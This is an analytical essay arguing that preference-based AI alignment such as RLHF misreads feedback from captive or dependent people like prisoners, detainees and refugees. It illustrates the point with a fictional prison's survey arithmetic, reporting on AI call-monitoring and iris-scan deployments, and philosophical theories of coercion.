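# Whose preferences count when people cannot freely refuse an AI system

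## Preference-based alignment and the assumption that feedback is voluntary

Preference-based alignment trains or steers an AI system using what people say or show they prefer. Alignment more broadly is the effort to make AI systems behave dependably in line with what humans value. Values are hard to engineer with, so researchers have mostly worked with preferences, which anyone can collect by offering people two things and noting which they pick. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who criticize this approach, write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it dominates both the theory and the practice of the field.

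The people who supply the choices used in preference-based alignment can usually refuse. A crowdworker can skip a task, and a chatbot user can close the product. Many people subject to AI systems do not have that freedom. Prisoners and immigration detainees are a captive population, held by an authority and unable to leave. Refugees living on aid, employees and care-home residents are a dependent population. They are legally free to leave, but they depend on the body that runs the system for income, care, shelter or legal status. When that body asks what they think of its software, their answers may reflect fear as much as preference, and the standard mathematical models do not account for fear.

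### How comparisons become a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most developers of large language models use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the steps. A developer shows people pairs of outputs and records which they prefer. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a single score. Finally, it trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

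The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry formula. Write r(a) and r(b) for the rewards of outputs a and b. Then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change it.

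The Bradley–Terry formula is a special case of the Boltzmann model of choice, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out. In this model, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. People choose at random when β = 0, and the probability that they choose the best option for them approaches 1 as β grows without limit. If there are two options, a and b, with expected utilities r(a) and r(b), the probability of choosing a is exp(βr(a)) divided by the sum of exp(βr(a)) and exp(βr(b)). Setting β to 1 and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

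To fit the rewards, the developer looks for the gap that makes the recorded answers most probable. If k people out of n choose a, the log-likelihood is k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P), which is highest when P = k/n. Solving for the gap gives

r(a) − r(b) = ln(k / (n − k))

So the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds in the answers. A real reward model is a neural network that generalises across millions of possible outputs, but it learns this same gap for any pair that many people have judged.

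A label "a over b" therefore means that this person gets more from a than from b, and if the label is wrong, the model treats it as a random error. A lower β moves the predicted answers towards an even split, but someone who prefers a will still choose it more than half the time, however careless they are. With enough answers, the fitted gap will therefore have the right sign. The model does not account for a person who prefers a but chooses b on purpose.

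Preference labels leave out a lot even when people give them without fear. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison does not record why someone made a choice or how strong the preference was, and that it gives people no way to separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. People also cannot raise issues that nobody asked about. The two researchers analysed what 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote in their own words about how an AI should behave. These respondents had no evident reason to fear the consequences of what they wrote. Of them, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, while others wanted expert opinion or unpopular views.

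### Where the method assumes that people are free

A choice is voluntary to the degree that it is free of controlling pressure. Practitioners of preference-based alignment assume voluntariness when they treat respondents as representative of people who did not respond, answers as candid, and continued use of a system as a sign that people accept it.

A fictional prison with invented numbers makes the effect of each assumption easy to calculate. It has 1,000 prisoners and 200 staff, and its managers are considering software to monitor phone calls. The managers ask 100 prisoners to choose between "no monitoring" and "monitoring". Suppose 60 of them really prefer no monitoring and 40 prefer monitoring. A prisoner might prefer monitoring without being an informer, for example because others force him to hand over his phone code and he wants somebody to notice. If everyone answers honestly, the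 fitted gap in favour of no monitoring is ln(60/40) = +0.41.

Now suppose half of the 60 objectors tick "monitoring" because they think it unwise to be on record as objecting. The managers count 30 answers against monitoring and 70 for it, and the fitted gap becomes ln(30/70) = −0.85. If those 30 people had stayed in their cells instead of answering falsely, the count would have been 30 against and 40 for, and the gap would have been ln(30/40) = −0.29.

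| What the 60 objectors do | Answers against monitoring | Answers for monitoring | Fitted gap in favour of no monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer candidly | 60 | 40 | +0.41 |
| Half give the opposite answer | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |
| Half do not take part | 30 | 40 | −0.29 |

Hiding an objection does more damage than staying away because it takes one answer from one side and adds one to the other. Ten false answers are enough to tie the count, and an eleventh reverses it, while twenty objectors would have to stay away to produce the same tie. The sign of the gap matters more than its size, since a system that optimises the reward will favour monitoring whether the gap is −0.85 or −0.01.

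More data will not help. With 100 answers, the usual 95 per cent interval around −0.85 runs from about −1.3 to −0.4. If the managers ask 500 prisoners and the same share of objectors hide, the interval narrows to about −1.0 to −0.7, and the managers become more confident in a false conclusion. A prison where 40 people want monitoring and 30 choose it out of fear produces the same 70 answers as a prison where 70 people want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, showing that behaviour alone, even with a bias towards simple explanations, cannot separate plausible accounts of what a person wants from absurd ones that predict the same choices. To tell the two prisons apart, the managers would need information about the pressure on the people answering, which the labels do not contain.

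Sincere answers can also mislead, because people with few options sometimes come to want less. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. This problem is distinct from concealment and needs a different remedy.

The assumption about leaving matters when preferences are inferred from behaviour without asking anyone. Economists infer "revealed" preferences from what people choose, and designers of recommender systems similarly treat the items people engage with as the items they find rewarding. Suppose the managers of the example prison skip the survey, switch the software on, and watch whether prisoners keep phoning. Let a prisoner's reward be 0 for not phoning, 3 for an unmonitored call and 2 for a monitored one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the prisoner takes an opportunity to phone 95 per cent of the time before the change and 88 per cent after it. The same prisoner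 would choose an unmonitored line over a monitored one 73 per cent of the time if offered both.

If the calls matter more, with rewards of 5 and 4, phoning falls only from 99 per cent to 98. The dislike of monitoring is just as strong as before, and the direct choice would still come out at 73 per cent. The more a prisoner needs the telephone, the less any objection to monitoring shows in the phone records, so inferences from continued use are weakest when people depend most on the service.

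Researchers who study technology adoption have for some time considered whether people use a system voluntarily. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale use as background, includes voluntariness of use among the variables that change how strongly other factors predict adoption, while the Bradley–Terry model has no variable for voluntariness.

### Users, deployers and affected persons

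The term "human feedback" also leaves unclear which humans are meant. The user of a system is the person who operates it. The deployer is the organization that decides to use it, such as a prison service, an employer or an aid agency. An affected person is anyone the system acts upon, whether or not they use it. With a chatbot, the user and the affected person are often the same individual, so treating them as one does little harm. In the example prison, they are different people. The prison service is the deployer, the users are those of the 200 staff who read the alerts, and the affected persons are the 1,000 prisoners and everyone they phone.

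Staff can also belong to a dependent population. Some software on sale to prisons flags officers who appear with prisoners in places where they should not be, and an officer who cannot object to that without risking their job is dependent in this sense.

Commercial feedback comes from users. LEO Technologies, a Texas company that sells monitoring software to prisons and jails, promises "Operator-First Design" on its website and reports more than 13,000 active end users, over 250 client agencies and more than a billion processed calls. If the company improves its alerts by asking those users which were helpful, it may produce software that is well aligned with investigators, but the people on the calls would have had no part in that feedback.

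Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role instead of with preferences, with the standards negotiated and agreed on by all relevant stakeholders. This would at least include the people affected. But the difficulty remains, because much of a party's bargaining power comes from being able to walk away, and prisoners cannot. Any agreement they sign with the prison service needs the same scrutiny as their answers to its surveys.

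Being unable to refuse is also different from lacking capacity, which is the ability to understand a choice and make it. Most prisoners can follow an explanation of call monitoring and form a view as well as anyone outside, but they have no safe way to say no and have it count. A person with advanced dementia who lives at home with a devoted family may be free of pressure but unable to weigh the question. Some care-home residents face both problems.

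Confusing a lack of capacity with a lack of voluntariness leads to the wrong remedy. For someone who lacks capacity, it can make sense to simplify the explanation or appoint another person to decide. Doing either to a competent prisoner is insulting, and appointing someone else also excludes the person who knows what it is like to be on the monitored line. When a prisoner cannot answer freely, the remedy has to change the prisoner's circumstances, or at least protect the answer from the people who control those circumstances.

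### AI monitoring of prison and detention calls

The example prison is fictional, but companies have sold AI monitoring of prisoners' calls in the United States since the late 2010s. In 2019, Suffolk County, New York, became an early pilot site for Verus, LEO Technologies' scanning system. The sheriff had asked the federal government for $700,000 and described the system as a tool against gangs and violent crime. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski, reporting for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, obtained county records showing that the jail later scanned up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month, covering a much wider range of subjects. At that time, Verus transcribed calls and searched the text for keywords. Good Morning America reported in 2019 that company investigators working inside the client agencies supplied the keywords, including regional prison slang.

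Securus Technologies, one of the two largest telephone providers to American prisons and jails, has used recordings of prisoners' calls to train AI models, which it began building in 2023. According to the technology site Futurism, it trained one model on seven years of calls by prisoners in Texas, for use in Texas. Securus can build others for a single state or county. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review in December 2025 that the tool could monitor communications in real time and detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". Scripps News reported that the tool had been in early use for about a year by then.

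In May 2026, LEO Technologies won a five-year contract worth more than $106 million from the Federal Bureau of Prisons to transcribe, translate and analyze prisoners' communications with AI, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract*. On July 27 it launched Verus Voice AI, which builds a voice identity for each speaker across all monitored calls and alerts investigators when a voice does not seem to match the personal identification number (PIN) the caller entered. Prisons normally attribute a call to the PIN's owner, but prisoners share, trade and steal PINs. "Qualified personnel" must review a finding before anyone acts on it, according to the company press release behind Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026).

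The company's product page is less restrained than its press release. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, found that the company uses the page to invite agencies to upload any voice sample and search for matches across all conversations, and offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified". The company is plainly telling agencies that part of the product's value to them lies in overriding the preferences of the people it affects.

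The sheriff's office in Orleans Parish, Louisiana, also plans to monitor jail calls with AI, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). In *U.S. jails expand continuous biometric monitoring as data rules lag*, Kimery (2026) describes wearable sensors and AI camera analytics spreading through correctional facilities while the rules on consent, retention and secondary use remain inconsistent.

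Immigration detention may be next. In the autumn of 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a request for information, which agencies use to find out what vendors could supply before committing to buy anything. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers in AI surveillance* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the system would combine voice biometrics, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detainees had been doing. ICE's chief information office would buy the system for the branch that carries out deportations. On October 27, the agency posted 133 answers to vendors' questions and confirmed a deadline of October 29. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the system would build voice profiles from calls already in the agency's archives, including profiles of people outside detention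 who answered the phone. ICE said it had not yet specified how long it would keep the profiles.

Someone who made one of those archived calls cannot respond to the new use by phoning less, because the call ended before the use that their choice to phone would supposedly justify.

The same agency had loosened its detention standards in June. Contractors may now rely more on AI tools to communicate with detainees, while still paying them a dollar a day for what the standards call "voluntary work", according to WPLG's *ICE says relaxed detention standards 'reduce the burden' on contractors* (2026). A detainee who finds the AI tool useless may have no easy way to seek help elsewhere.

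### The stated benefits and the objection about consent

The companies' case deserves consideration, partly because some of the benefits would go to prisoners. Securus Technologies says its newer products let investigators find threats before they escalate, and one of its press releases promises "predictive intelligence at scale". LEO Technologies' voice tool could protect people whose PINs others have taken by force. The company also advertises the detection of mental distress and suicide risk in calls, and its video product is meant to spot falls, fights and situations that could lead to sexual assault. It also markets its products as a way to ease understaffing. According to Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior*, the company estimates that American institutions spend 62.7 million staff hours a year on counting and monitoring,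 and that automation could free 37.6 million of them for other work, such as medical escorts and rehabilitation.

These are sellers' claims, and the evidence behind them is thin. In 2019 LEO officials told reporters that the system had prevented dozens of suicide attempts over two years, but that count doesn't show how many of the attempts staff would have stopped anyway. The company currently reports roughly one "notable incident" for every 30,000 calls it processes. Preventing one death might justify a great deal of listening, but nearly all of the monitored conversations involve nothing of the kind.

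People who cannot refuse voice matching also bear the consequences of its errors. Biometric Update notes that a voice match could influence disciplinary inquiries, housing decisions and referrals for criminal investigation, which is why the promise of human review matters. Review can catch a false match, but it does not let anyone decline the matching.

Officials sometimes treat objections as a way to improve the product. An associate warden in California named Lewis told The Marshall Project (2025) that he welcomed ethical concerns about AI tools because they would lead to more research and "a more advanced and a better product". That attitude is more open than many vendors', and criticism may well improve a tool. But if objections count only as requests for a better version, a prisoner who doesn't want the tool at all has no way to register that objection.

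Deployers can point to consent because a recorded message tells both parties that the call is being recorded, and they carry on talking. Futurism reports that Bianca Tylek, who directs the prisoners' advocacy group Worth Rises, calls this "coercive consent" because prisoners have no other way to keep in touch with their families. Her objection fits the example prison, where staying on the line shows that a prisoner prefers a monitored call to no call, but not whether they approve of monitoring.

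Telling prisoners that their calls are recorded is also different from telling them that the recordings may be used to train an AI model. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* says that prisoners probably do not know their conversations could be used this way. Tylek adds that Securus pays them nothing for the data and charges them for the calls it collects the data from. So even if staying on the line counts as consent to recording, it would take a further argument to show that it also counts as consent to training.

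A prison service could reply that it never needed consent, since prisons search cells without asking and may have the legal power to monitor calls on the same basis. That may be right, but a deployer that takes this line can no longer cite prisoners' continued use of the phones as a sign that they accept the software. It would have to defend the monitoring on its merits to people who might reasonably reject it. The reply is also weaker for relatives outside, who are not subject to prison discipline. They can hang up, but they would then lose contact with someone who cannot call them any other way.

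Tylek's phrase, however, implies more than the arithmetic shows. The prisoners' options are enough to show that continued calling is poor evidence of approval. The claim that the arrangement coerces anyone is a moral one, and a defender of the prison can point out that a monitored call leaves the prisoner better off than no call. Whether an offer that improves someone's situation can still be coercive depends on what it is compared with, and the monitored call seems coercive when compared with an ordinary private call but not when compared with no call.

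## Testing whether people can refuse: threats, offers and coercive offers

Philosophers judge a proposal against a situation they call its baseline. They have argued over how to choose baselines since 1969, when Robert Nozick published an essay called "Coercion". Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces most of the modern discussion to that essay. Nozick and his critics agree that robbers coerce their victims, but disagree about whether offers to desperate people can be coercive. A prisoner's monitored phone call looks a lot like such an offer. Each theory depends on a different fact about the situation, but a deployer can establish most of those facts without first deciding which theory is right.

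### The expected course of events

Nozick distinguished threats from offers. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off for refusing than they would be in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off for agreeing. A robber who demands "your money or your life" makes a threat, because people normally keep both. Nozick held that threats coerce and offers normally do not, but that a threat coerces only if the victim gives in at least partly to avoid the harm. A robber does not coerce someone who thinks the gun is a toy and hands over the money out of pity.

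In Nozick's best-known case, an owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. Today the owner promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer. Nozick thought it was a threat because he compared it with a moral baseline, meaning what would happen if people behaved as morality requires, in which case nobody would beat the slave or own him. When the normal and moral baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers.

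Sometimes the recipient of a proposal prefers what would normally happen to what morally should happen. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) recounts Nozick's case of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. The supplier presumably ought not to sell the drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the new demand is compared with that sale and counts as a threat.

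Suppose the hypothetical prison has always allowed private calls and now requires prisoners to accept monitoring if they want to make calls. This is a threat to the current prisoners when measured against the expected course of events. A prisoner who arrives two years later has no reason to expect a private call, so the same rule is an offer to him, even though the software is the same and he needs the phone just as much. If the expected course of events is the only baseline, a deployer can therefore turn a threat into an offer by waiting. The moral baseline prevents this, but applying it requires already knowing whether prisoners have a right to private calls.

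The expected baseline also wrongly counts ordinary price rises as threats. A butcher who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected to be, but he isn't threatening them. Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, proposed a different baseline. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on his argument, it is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Withholding a benefit is then a threat only when the proposer has the recipient in his power. This requires that the recipient cannot readily get the benefit elsewhere, that he needs it to avoid a serious decline in his welfare, and that the proposer demands an unfair price. The butcher doesn't meet the first condition, because his customers can go to another butcher. A prisoner with access to only one phone system has no alternative and usually needs the contact, so the remaining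 dispute is whether monitoring counts as an unfair price.

Zimmerman answers Frankfurt with an example from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He has no duty to give and is asking for something just, but he still seems to be making a coercive threat. The example is evidence against Frankfurt's requirement that the price be unfair, but not against his requirements of dependency and need.

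It is also unclear how much to subtract. If we remove only the monitoring rule, the prisoner has a private call; if we remove the phone service, he has no call; and if we remove the prison, he is at home with his own phone. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg met the same problem in the case of a banker who tells a woman behind on her mortgage that he will not foreclose if she sleeps with him. With an ordinary banker she would lose the house anyway, so the proposal looks like an offer, although most people would call it a threat. Feinberg tried several baselines on cases like this. According to *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a handout from the same course, he concluded that none of them was correct and that a baseline giving the right answer did so by accident.

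### Offers that leave one acceptable choice

Feinberg looked instead at the options a proposal leaves open. In his most discussed example, a woman's child will die without surgery she cannot afford, and a millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. He did not cause the illness or her poverty, and he will do nothing if she refuses. His offer gives her an option she did not have. Feinberg still called it coercive because it leaves her only one choice she can accept. He described such proposals as freedom-enhancing coercive offers.

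He also treated pressure as a matter of degree. The pressure to comply is what a person loses by refusing minus what they lose by complying, both measured by their own values. In the example prison, suppose again that a prisoner's reward is 0 for no call, 2 for a monitored call and 3 for a private one. Starting from private calls, the prisoner loses 3 by refusing the monitoring rule and 1 by complying, so the pressure is 2. If calls matter more to him, with rewards of 4 for a monitored call and 5 for a private one, he loses 5 by refusing and still loses 1 by complying, so the pressure rises to 4.

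The value of the private call cancels out of this subtraction:

pressure = (private − none) − (private − monitored) = monitored − none

So Feinberg's measure gives the same result whichever baseline we use. That result equals the gap that the Bradley–Terry formula would fit to the prisoner's phone records. A developer who infers approval from the prisoner continuing to call is therefore measuring the pressure on the prisoner and recording it as a preference for the product.

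A large gap doesn't prove coercion, because a well-paid executive offered an enormous bonus also has a lot to lose by refusing. The theory needs a threshold for how bad refusal must be. Zimmerman, who uses a similar subtraction, admits he cannot locate it precisely. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, suggests placing it roughly where refusal would leave a person unable to carry on the life they have. Unlike the executive, a parent who would lose their only regular contact with their children could well reach that point.

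The best counterexample to Feinberg comes from the political theorist Alan Wertheimer. A surgeon tells a patient with gangrene that she will probably die unless she has her leg amputated. The patient has no acceptable alternative to signing the consent form, yet nobody thinks the surgeon coerces her or that her consent is invalid. So a lack of acceptable options cannot be enough on its own to show coercion or invalidate consent.

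On Garnett's account, a person suffers coercion when she is subject to someone else's will. This requires that she act because she believes it is the only way to avoid a sufficiently bad outcome, that the other person have deliberately helped to bring this about, and that the other person have a purpose she does not share. The last condition separates the surgeon from the millionaire, because the surgeon and the patient both want her to live, while the millionaire wants something the mother does not. The condition can also apply to part of a proposal. If a doctor gives someone in pain a new drug both to relieve the pain and to test the drug, a patient who shares only the first aim is subject to the doctor's will with respect to the test.

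Many AI systems have mixed purposes of this kind. A care-home resident may want a sensor that calls for help when she falls, but not want to help the home decide how few staff it can employ at night. If the same sensor does both, the home can't infer her view of the staffing plan from her agreement to the alarm.

Feinberg thought that consent could also be good enough for one purpose but not for another. He held that the mother's agreement would give the millionaire a defence to a charge of rape but would not entitle him to sue her for breaking the deal. The handout says this verdict "looks dated", and many readers will agree. But the general point holds even if Feinberg was wrong about this case, and it supports treating a prisoner's consent to recording separately from consent to training.

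### What the deployer already owes

Wertheimer kept the moral baseline. As Gauthier describes Wertheimer's test in *Just Bargains*, a proposal is coercive if it both leaves the person no reasonable choice but to accept and leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer. By this test, the millionaire's proposal is not coercive, because the mother has no right to his money, and neither is the surgeon's, because nobody has a right to a gangrene cure that does not exist.

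Wertheimer's drowning case shows that the baselines can lead to different answers. A man in a boat offers to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The swimmer is better off paying than drowning, so by the expected course of events this is an offer. If the man has a duty to rescue him for free, as a lifeguard clearly would, the swimmer is worse off paying than he has a right to be, so by the moral baseline it is a threat. *Coercion and coercive offers (2026)*, the course's handout on Wertheimer, notes that such an offer would leave the swimmer better off than he is but worse off than he should be.

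Garnett presents two cases that make it hard to explain coercion without appealing to rights. A private pharmacist charges $50, a reasonable and affordable price, for a medicine that the customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 bribe. In both cases the customer pays $50 or goes without. Only the second customer could reasonably ask for the money back on the ground that the pharmacist coerced the payment, because only he already had a right to the medicine.

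Scott Anderson objects to rights-based theories of coercion in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008). A policeman who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot uses much the same technique as the gunman, but if the policeman's threat is justified, a rights-based theory seems to imply that he is not coercing anyone. Anderson finds this strange because states limit who may use coercion even for good ends, which requires them to recognize coercion when it serves those ends. A prison service that has the right to monitor calls may still be coercing the people who make them.

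Gauthier raises a different objection, that the theory assumes what it should prove. Wertheimer's judgment about the millionaire depends on the state's refusal to pay for the child's surgery, which he treats as a background fact like gangrene. But a different health policy would save the child without the millionaire, while no medical system could offer the gangrene patient a cure that does not exist. The test cannot establish whether the mother has a right to health care for her child. If she does, someone has already denied her what she is owed.

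I think this objection is weaker against Wertheimer than it looks, because his test depends only on what the millionaire owes her, and a right against the state would not determine what he owes.

It is much stronger when the proposer is a public body. If a prisoner has a right to private calls, he holds it against the prison service. To apply the test, the service's managers must first decide whether he has that right, which is the question they and the prisoners disagree about, and they have an interest in the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

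His reason for permitting the millionaire's offer also gives different results in other cases. As Gauthier explains, Wertheimer would let an employer's demand for sex count as coercive partly because employers who could not make it would still need workers and would hire them on better terms. Banning the millionaire's offer would only remove the offer. Deployers usually resemble the employer. If the law stopped an aid agency from requiring iris scans, the agency would still exist to distribute food, and a care home under a similar ban would still need residents.

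### Who closed off the better options

Zimmerman wanted an account of coercive offers that did not depend on rights. He proposed that an offer is coercive when the person receiving it would strongly prefer to start from a different, feasible situation and the proposer actively prevents them from doing so.

Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a bad job as an alternative to starving. The other owner had no part in the kidnapping but reaches the man first and makes an equally bad offer. Both exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him. The prevention can be less drastic than kidnapping. Someone who removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat, and later charges him his life savings for a rescue, makes a coercive offer even without pushing him into the water. Zimmerman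 is inclined to say the same of a trader who corners the market in penicillin and sells it to an infected patient at an outrageous price. A trader who holds the only penicillin left after an accident merely exploits the patient.

A prison that bans mobile phones and licenses a single phone company is like the trader who corners the market. On this account, the prison cannot defend monitoring by saying that a monitored call is better than none, because the prison itself removed any third option.

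The main objection comes from Lawrence Alexander. A later encyclopedia entry, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, explains that capitalists could give all their capital to their workers. This is feasible and the workers would prefer it, but the capitalists prevent it by keeping the capital. Under the theory, nearly every wage offer would then be coercive, so the theory could no longer be used to pick out the bad ones.

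Zimmerman partly answered this in his original article by distinguishing preventing someone from having a thing from merely not giving it to them. Keeping one's money would be not giving. But owners also call the police when workers occupy a factory, which looks like preventing. Denying that this counts would require saying that the owners are entitled to the factory, and the theory was supposed to do without such claims. Alexander's objection therefore shows that the theory needs some view about property, though not that all wage offers coerce.

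The theory has a similar problem in prisons, for a different reason. Prisoners would strongly prefer to be free, and the prison prevents it, so every offer the prison makes would seem coercive, even a place in a pottery class. Zimmerman's discussion of plea bargaining suggests a way to narrow the theory. One prosecutor brings a serious charge because he believes he can prove it, and later thinks of offering a deal. Another brings the same charge on weak evidence to frighten the defendant into a deal. Both remove the defendant's better option, but only the second seems to coerce, because he removes it to get the deal. Prisons don't confine people to get them into pottery classes, so by this test the class would not be a coercive offer. But if a prison closed an unmonitored phone line so that prisoners would have to use a monitored one, offering the monitored line would be coercive.

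A 2026 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* tries to define coercion without finding it everywhere. Its author's summary, *Are Markets Coercive?*, disputes the legal theorist Robert Hale's 1923 argument that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's power to exclude others. By that reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. The article also rejects the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive. It proposes identifying coercion without reference to rights and then judging how serious it is. A company town with one employer is a serious case, while a competitive market with a decent safety net usually is not.

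This correction is sensible, and it puts prison telephones near the serious end because a prisoner has one supplier and no safety net. But it includes no cut-off, so a deployer still has to decide how to handle an intermediate case.

### Coercion, undue influence and exploitation

People often use "coercion" for any pressure they dislike, which leads to the wrong remedies. Undue influence is pressure or reward strong enough to distort a person's judgement of the risks. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, even if that person sees the risks clearly. Garnett separates exploitation from coercion with the example of a starving man who sells a kidney for $1,000. If the buyer had paid a million dollars, the man would have had just as little choice, but it would be much harder to say the buyer exploited him.

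Suppose the managers of the example prison offer a year of free calls to anyone who enrols a voiceprint, a digital model of the voice that software can use to identify a speaker. If prisoners who decline lose their existing calls, the managers are coercing them, and the remedy is to restore those calls, not to increase the reward. If prisoners can decline without losing anything, but the free calls lead some to ignore the risk that their voiceprint will be used in a disciplinary hearing, the problem is undue influence. The managers should shrink the reward, explain the risk and allow time to reconsider. If prisoners understand the risk but the prison sells their voiceprints for far more than the calls are worth, it is exploiting them and should pay them more or stop selling.

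The remedies can conflict, because raising the payment makes exploitation less likely but undue influence more likely. Paying prisoners for recordings that a company uses to train its models would address one of Bianca Tylek's complaints about Securus, but it would not give them another way to phone home.

The same confusion arises over paying people to take part in medical research. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, Millum and Garnett observe that members of ethics committees widely believe payment can coerce, while most philosophers reply that it cannot, because a payment is an offer. They propose that the two groups are using different concepts of coercion. One is coercion that makes an agreement unenforceable, and the other, which Garnett developed in his earlier article, is coercion that is bad to undergo even when nobody has violated anyone's rights.

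That distinction matters for preference-based alignment because we can ask both whether feedback is evidence of approval and whether it gives permission. Whether the prison may rely on a prisoner's consent depends partly on what it owes him, but whatever his rights are, the fact that he keeps making calls is only weak evidence that he approves.

### Four questions for a deployer

A deployer can begin by asking what happens to someone who says no. The answer should cover what happens in practice, including delays, loss of privileges and suspicion from staff, and not just what the policy promises. If nobody has refused, the deployer does not yet know how refusals are treated. The deployer should ask separately about people who already have the service and people applying for it, since a new condition can take something away from the first group while adding an option for the second.

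It should then ask what made the alternatives so poor. If a decision by the deployer did, the deployer can often reverse it. If a war or an illness did, the deployer has not coerced anyone in Zimmerman's sense, but it may still have power over the person.

The third question is what the deployer owes the person whether or not they accept the AI system. It helps to list these obligations from the law, the contract and the organization's stated mission before discussing the technology, because otherwise people tend to treat the existing service as the standard. Where the deployer and the affected people disagree about a right, someone other than the deployer should decide.

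Finally, the deployer should ask whether it gains from people's lack of alternatives. One way to find out is to imagine that everyone affected could get the same service elsewhere. If the deployer would then have to drop the condition or pay people to accept it, it is gaining from their lack of alternatives.

### Iris scans and food aid

Refugee aid is the hardest of the common cases, because the deployer is usually trying to help and did not cause the emergency. In 2016 the UN's World Food Programme introduced iris scanning in the supermarkets of Zaatari, a camp for Syrian refugees in Jordan. A shopper looks into a scanner at the till, and the system checks the iris against the UN refugee agency's registration database, confirms that the account has enough money, and takes the payment. The World Food Programme promised more efficient and accountable aid and easier shopping. Refugees also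 benefit from no longer having a card to lose. But the till records the same information whether a shopper likes the scanner or hates it.

The agency's dispute with the Houthi authorities in Yemen shows how much can depend on registration. The agency had a serious reason for wanting to register recipients biometrically, because people were diverting food from those who needed it. When talks stalled in June 2019, it partially suspended aid in the capital, Sanaa. About 850,000 residents were affected, although the authorities, not they, had refused registration. The agency continued nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing women.

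Agreeing to a scan can also have consequences long afterwards. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected personal data, including biometrics, from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi government then submitted at least 830,000 names, with data on each person, to Myanmar, the country they had fled, so that it could assess them for return. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, who had registered to get the card they needed for aid. Their receipts recorded whether they agreed to share data with Myanmar, but were in English, which only three of them could read. The refugee agency denied wrongdoing and said its staff had explained the purposes and obtained consent.

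In his work on the coercer's power, Anderson points out that giving in to a demand does not necessarily free a person from whoever made it, and may strengthen the coercer's position next time. Someone who hands over an iris scan, unlike someone who hands over a bag of grain, gives the holder a means of identifying them for life, and the holder can add new uses without asking again.

### Where the accounts disagree

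The table applies the four questions to typical versions of four cases. It assumes that the prison has one phone system, refugees in the camp have little other income, the worker has some chance of another job, and the care-home applicant cannot manage safely alone.

| Condition | What happens after a refusal | Who made the alternatives poor | What the deployer owes anyway | Whether the deployer gains from the lack of alternatives |
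|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls home only if monitored | The prisoner loses phone contact | Mainly the prison | Safe custody and some family contact; the right to a private call is in dispute | Yes, it obtains recordings that few would volunteer |
| Food aid only with an iris scan | The refugee may go hungry | War, and sometimes limits on work set by the host state | Food according to need, if the agency takes its mission seriously | Partly, though less fraud also leaves more food for refugees |
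| A job only with productivity tracking | The worker looks elsewhere | The labour market, sometimes with the employer's help | Agreed pay, safe conditions and any privacy the law protects | Yes, if it can set harsher targets because workers cannot leave |
| A care place only with room sensors | The applicant waits or goes without care | Frailty and a shortage of places | Care and privacy under the law and the contract | Yes, if the sensors mainly save on staff |

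The same facts lead to different verdicts, depending on the theory.

| Condition | Feinberg | Wertheimer | Zimmerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored calls | Coercive if losing contact is unacceptable | Coercive only if the prison owes private calls | Coercive if the prison closed other lines to secure monitoring |
| Iris scan for food | Coercive | Coercive if the agency owes food without a scan | Not coercive, unless the agency blocks other aid or work |
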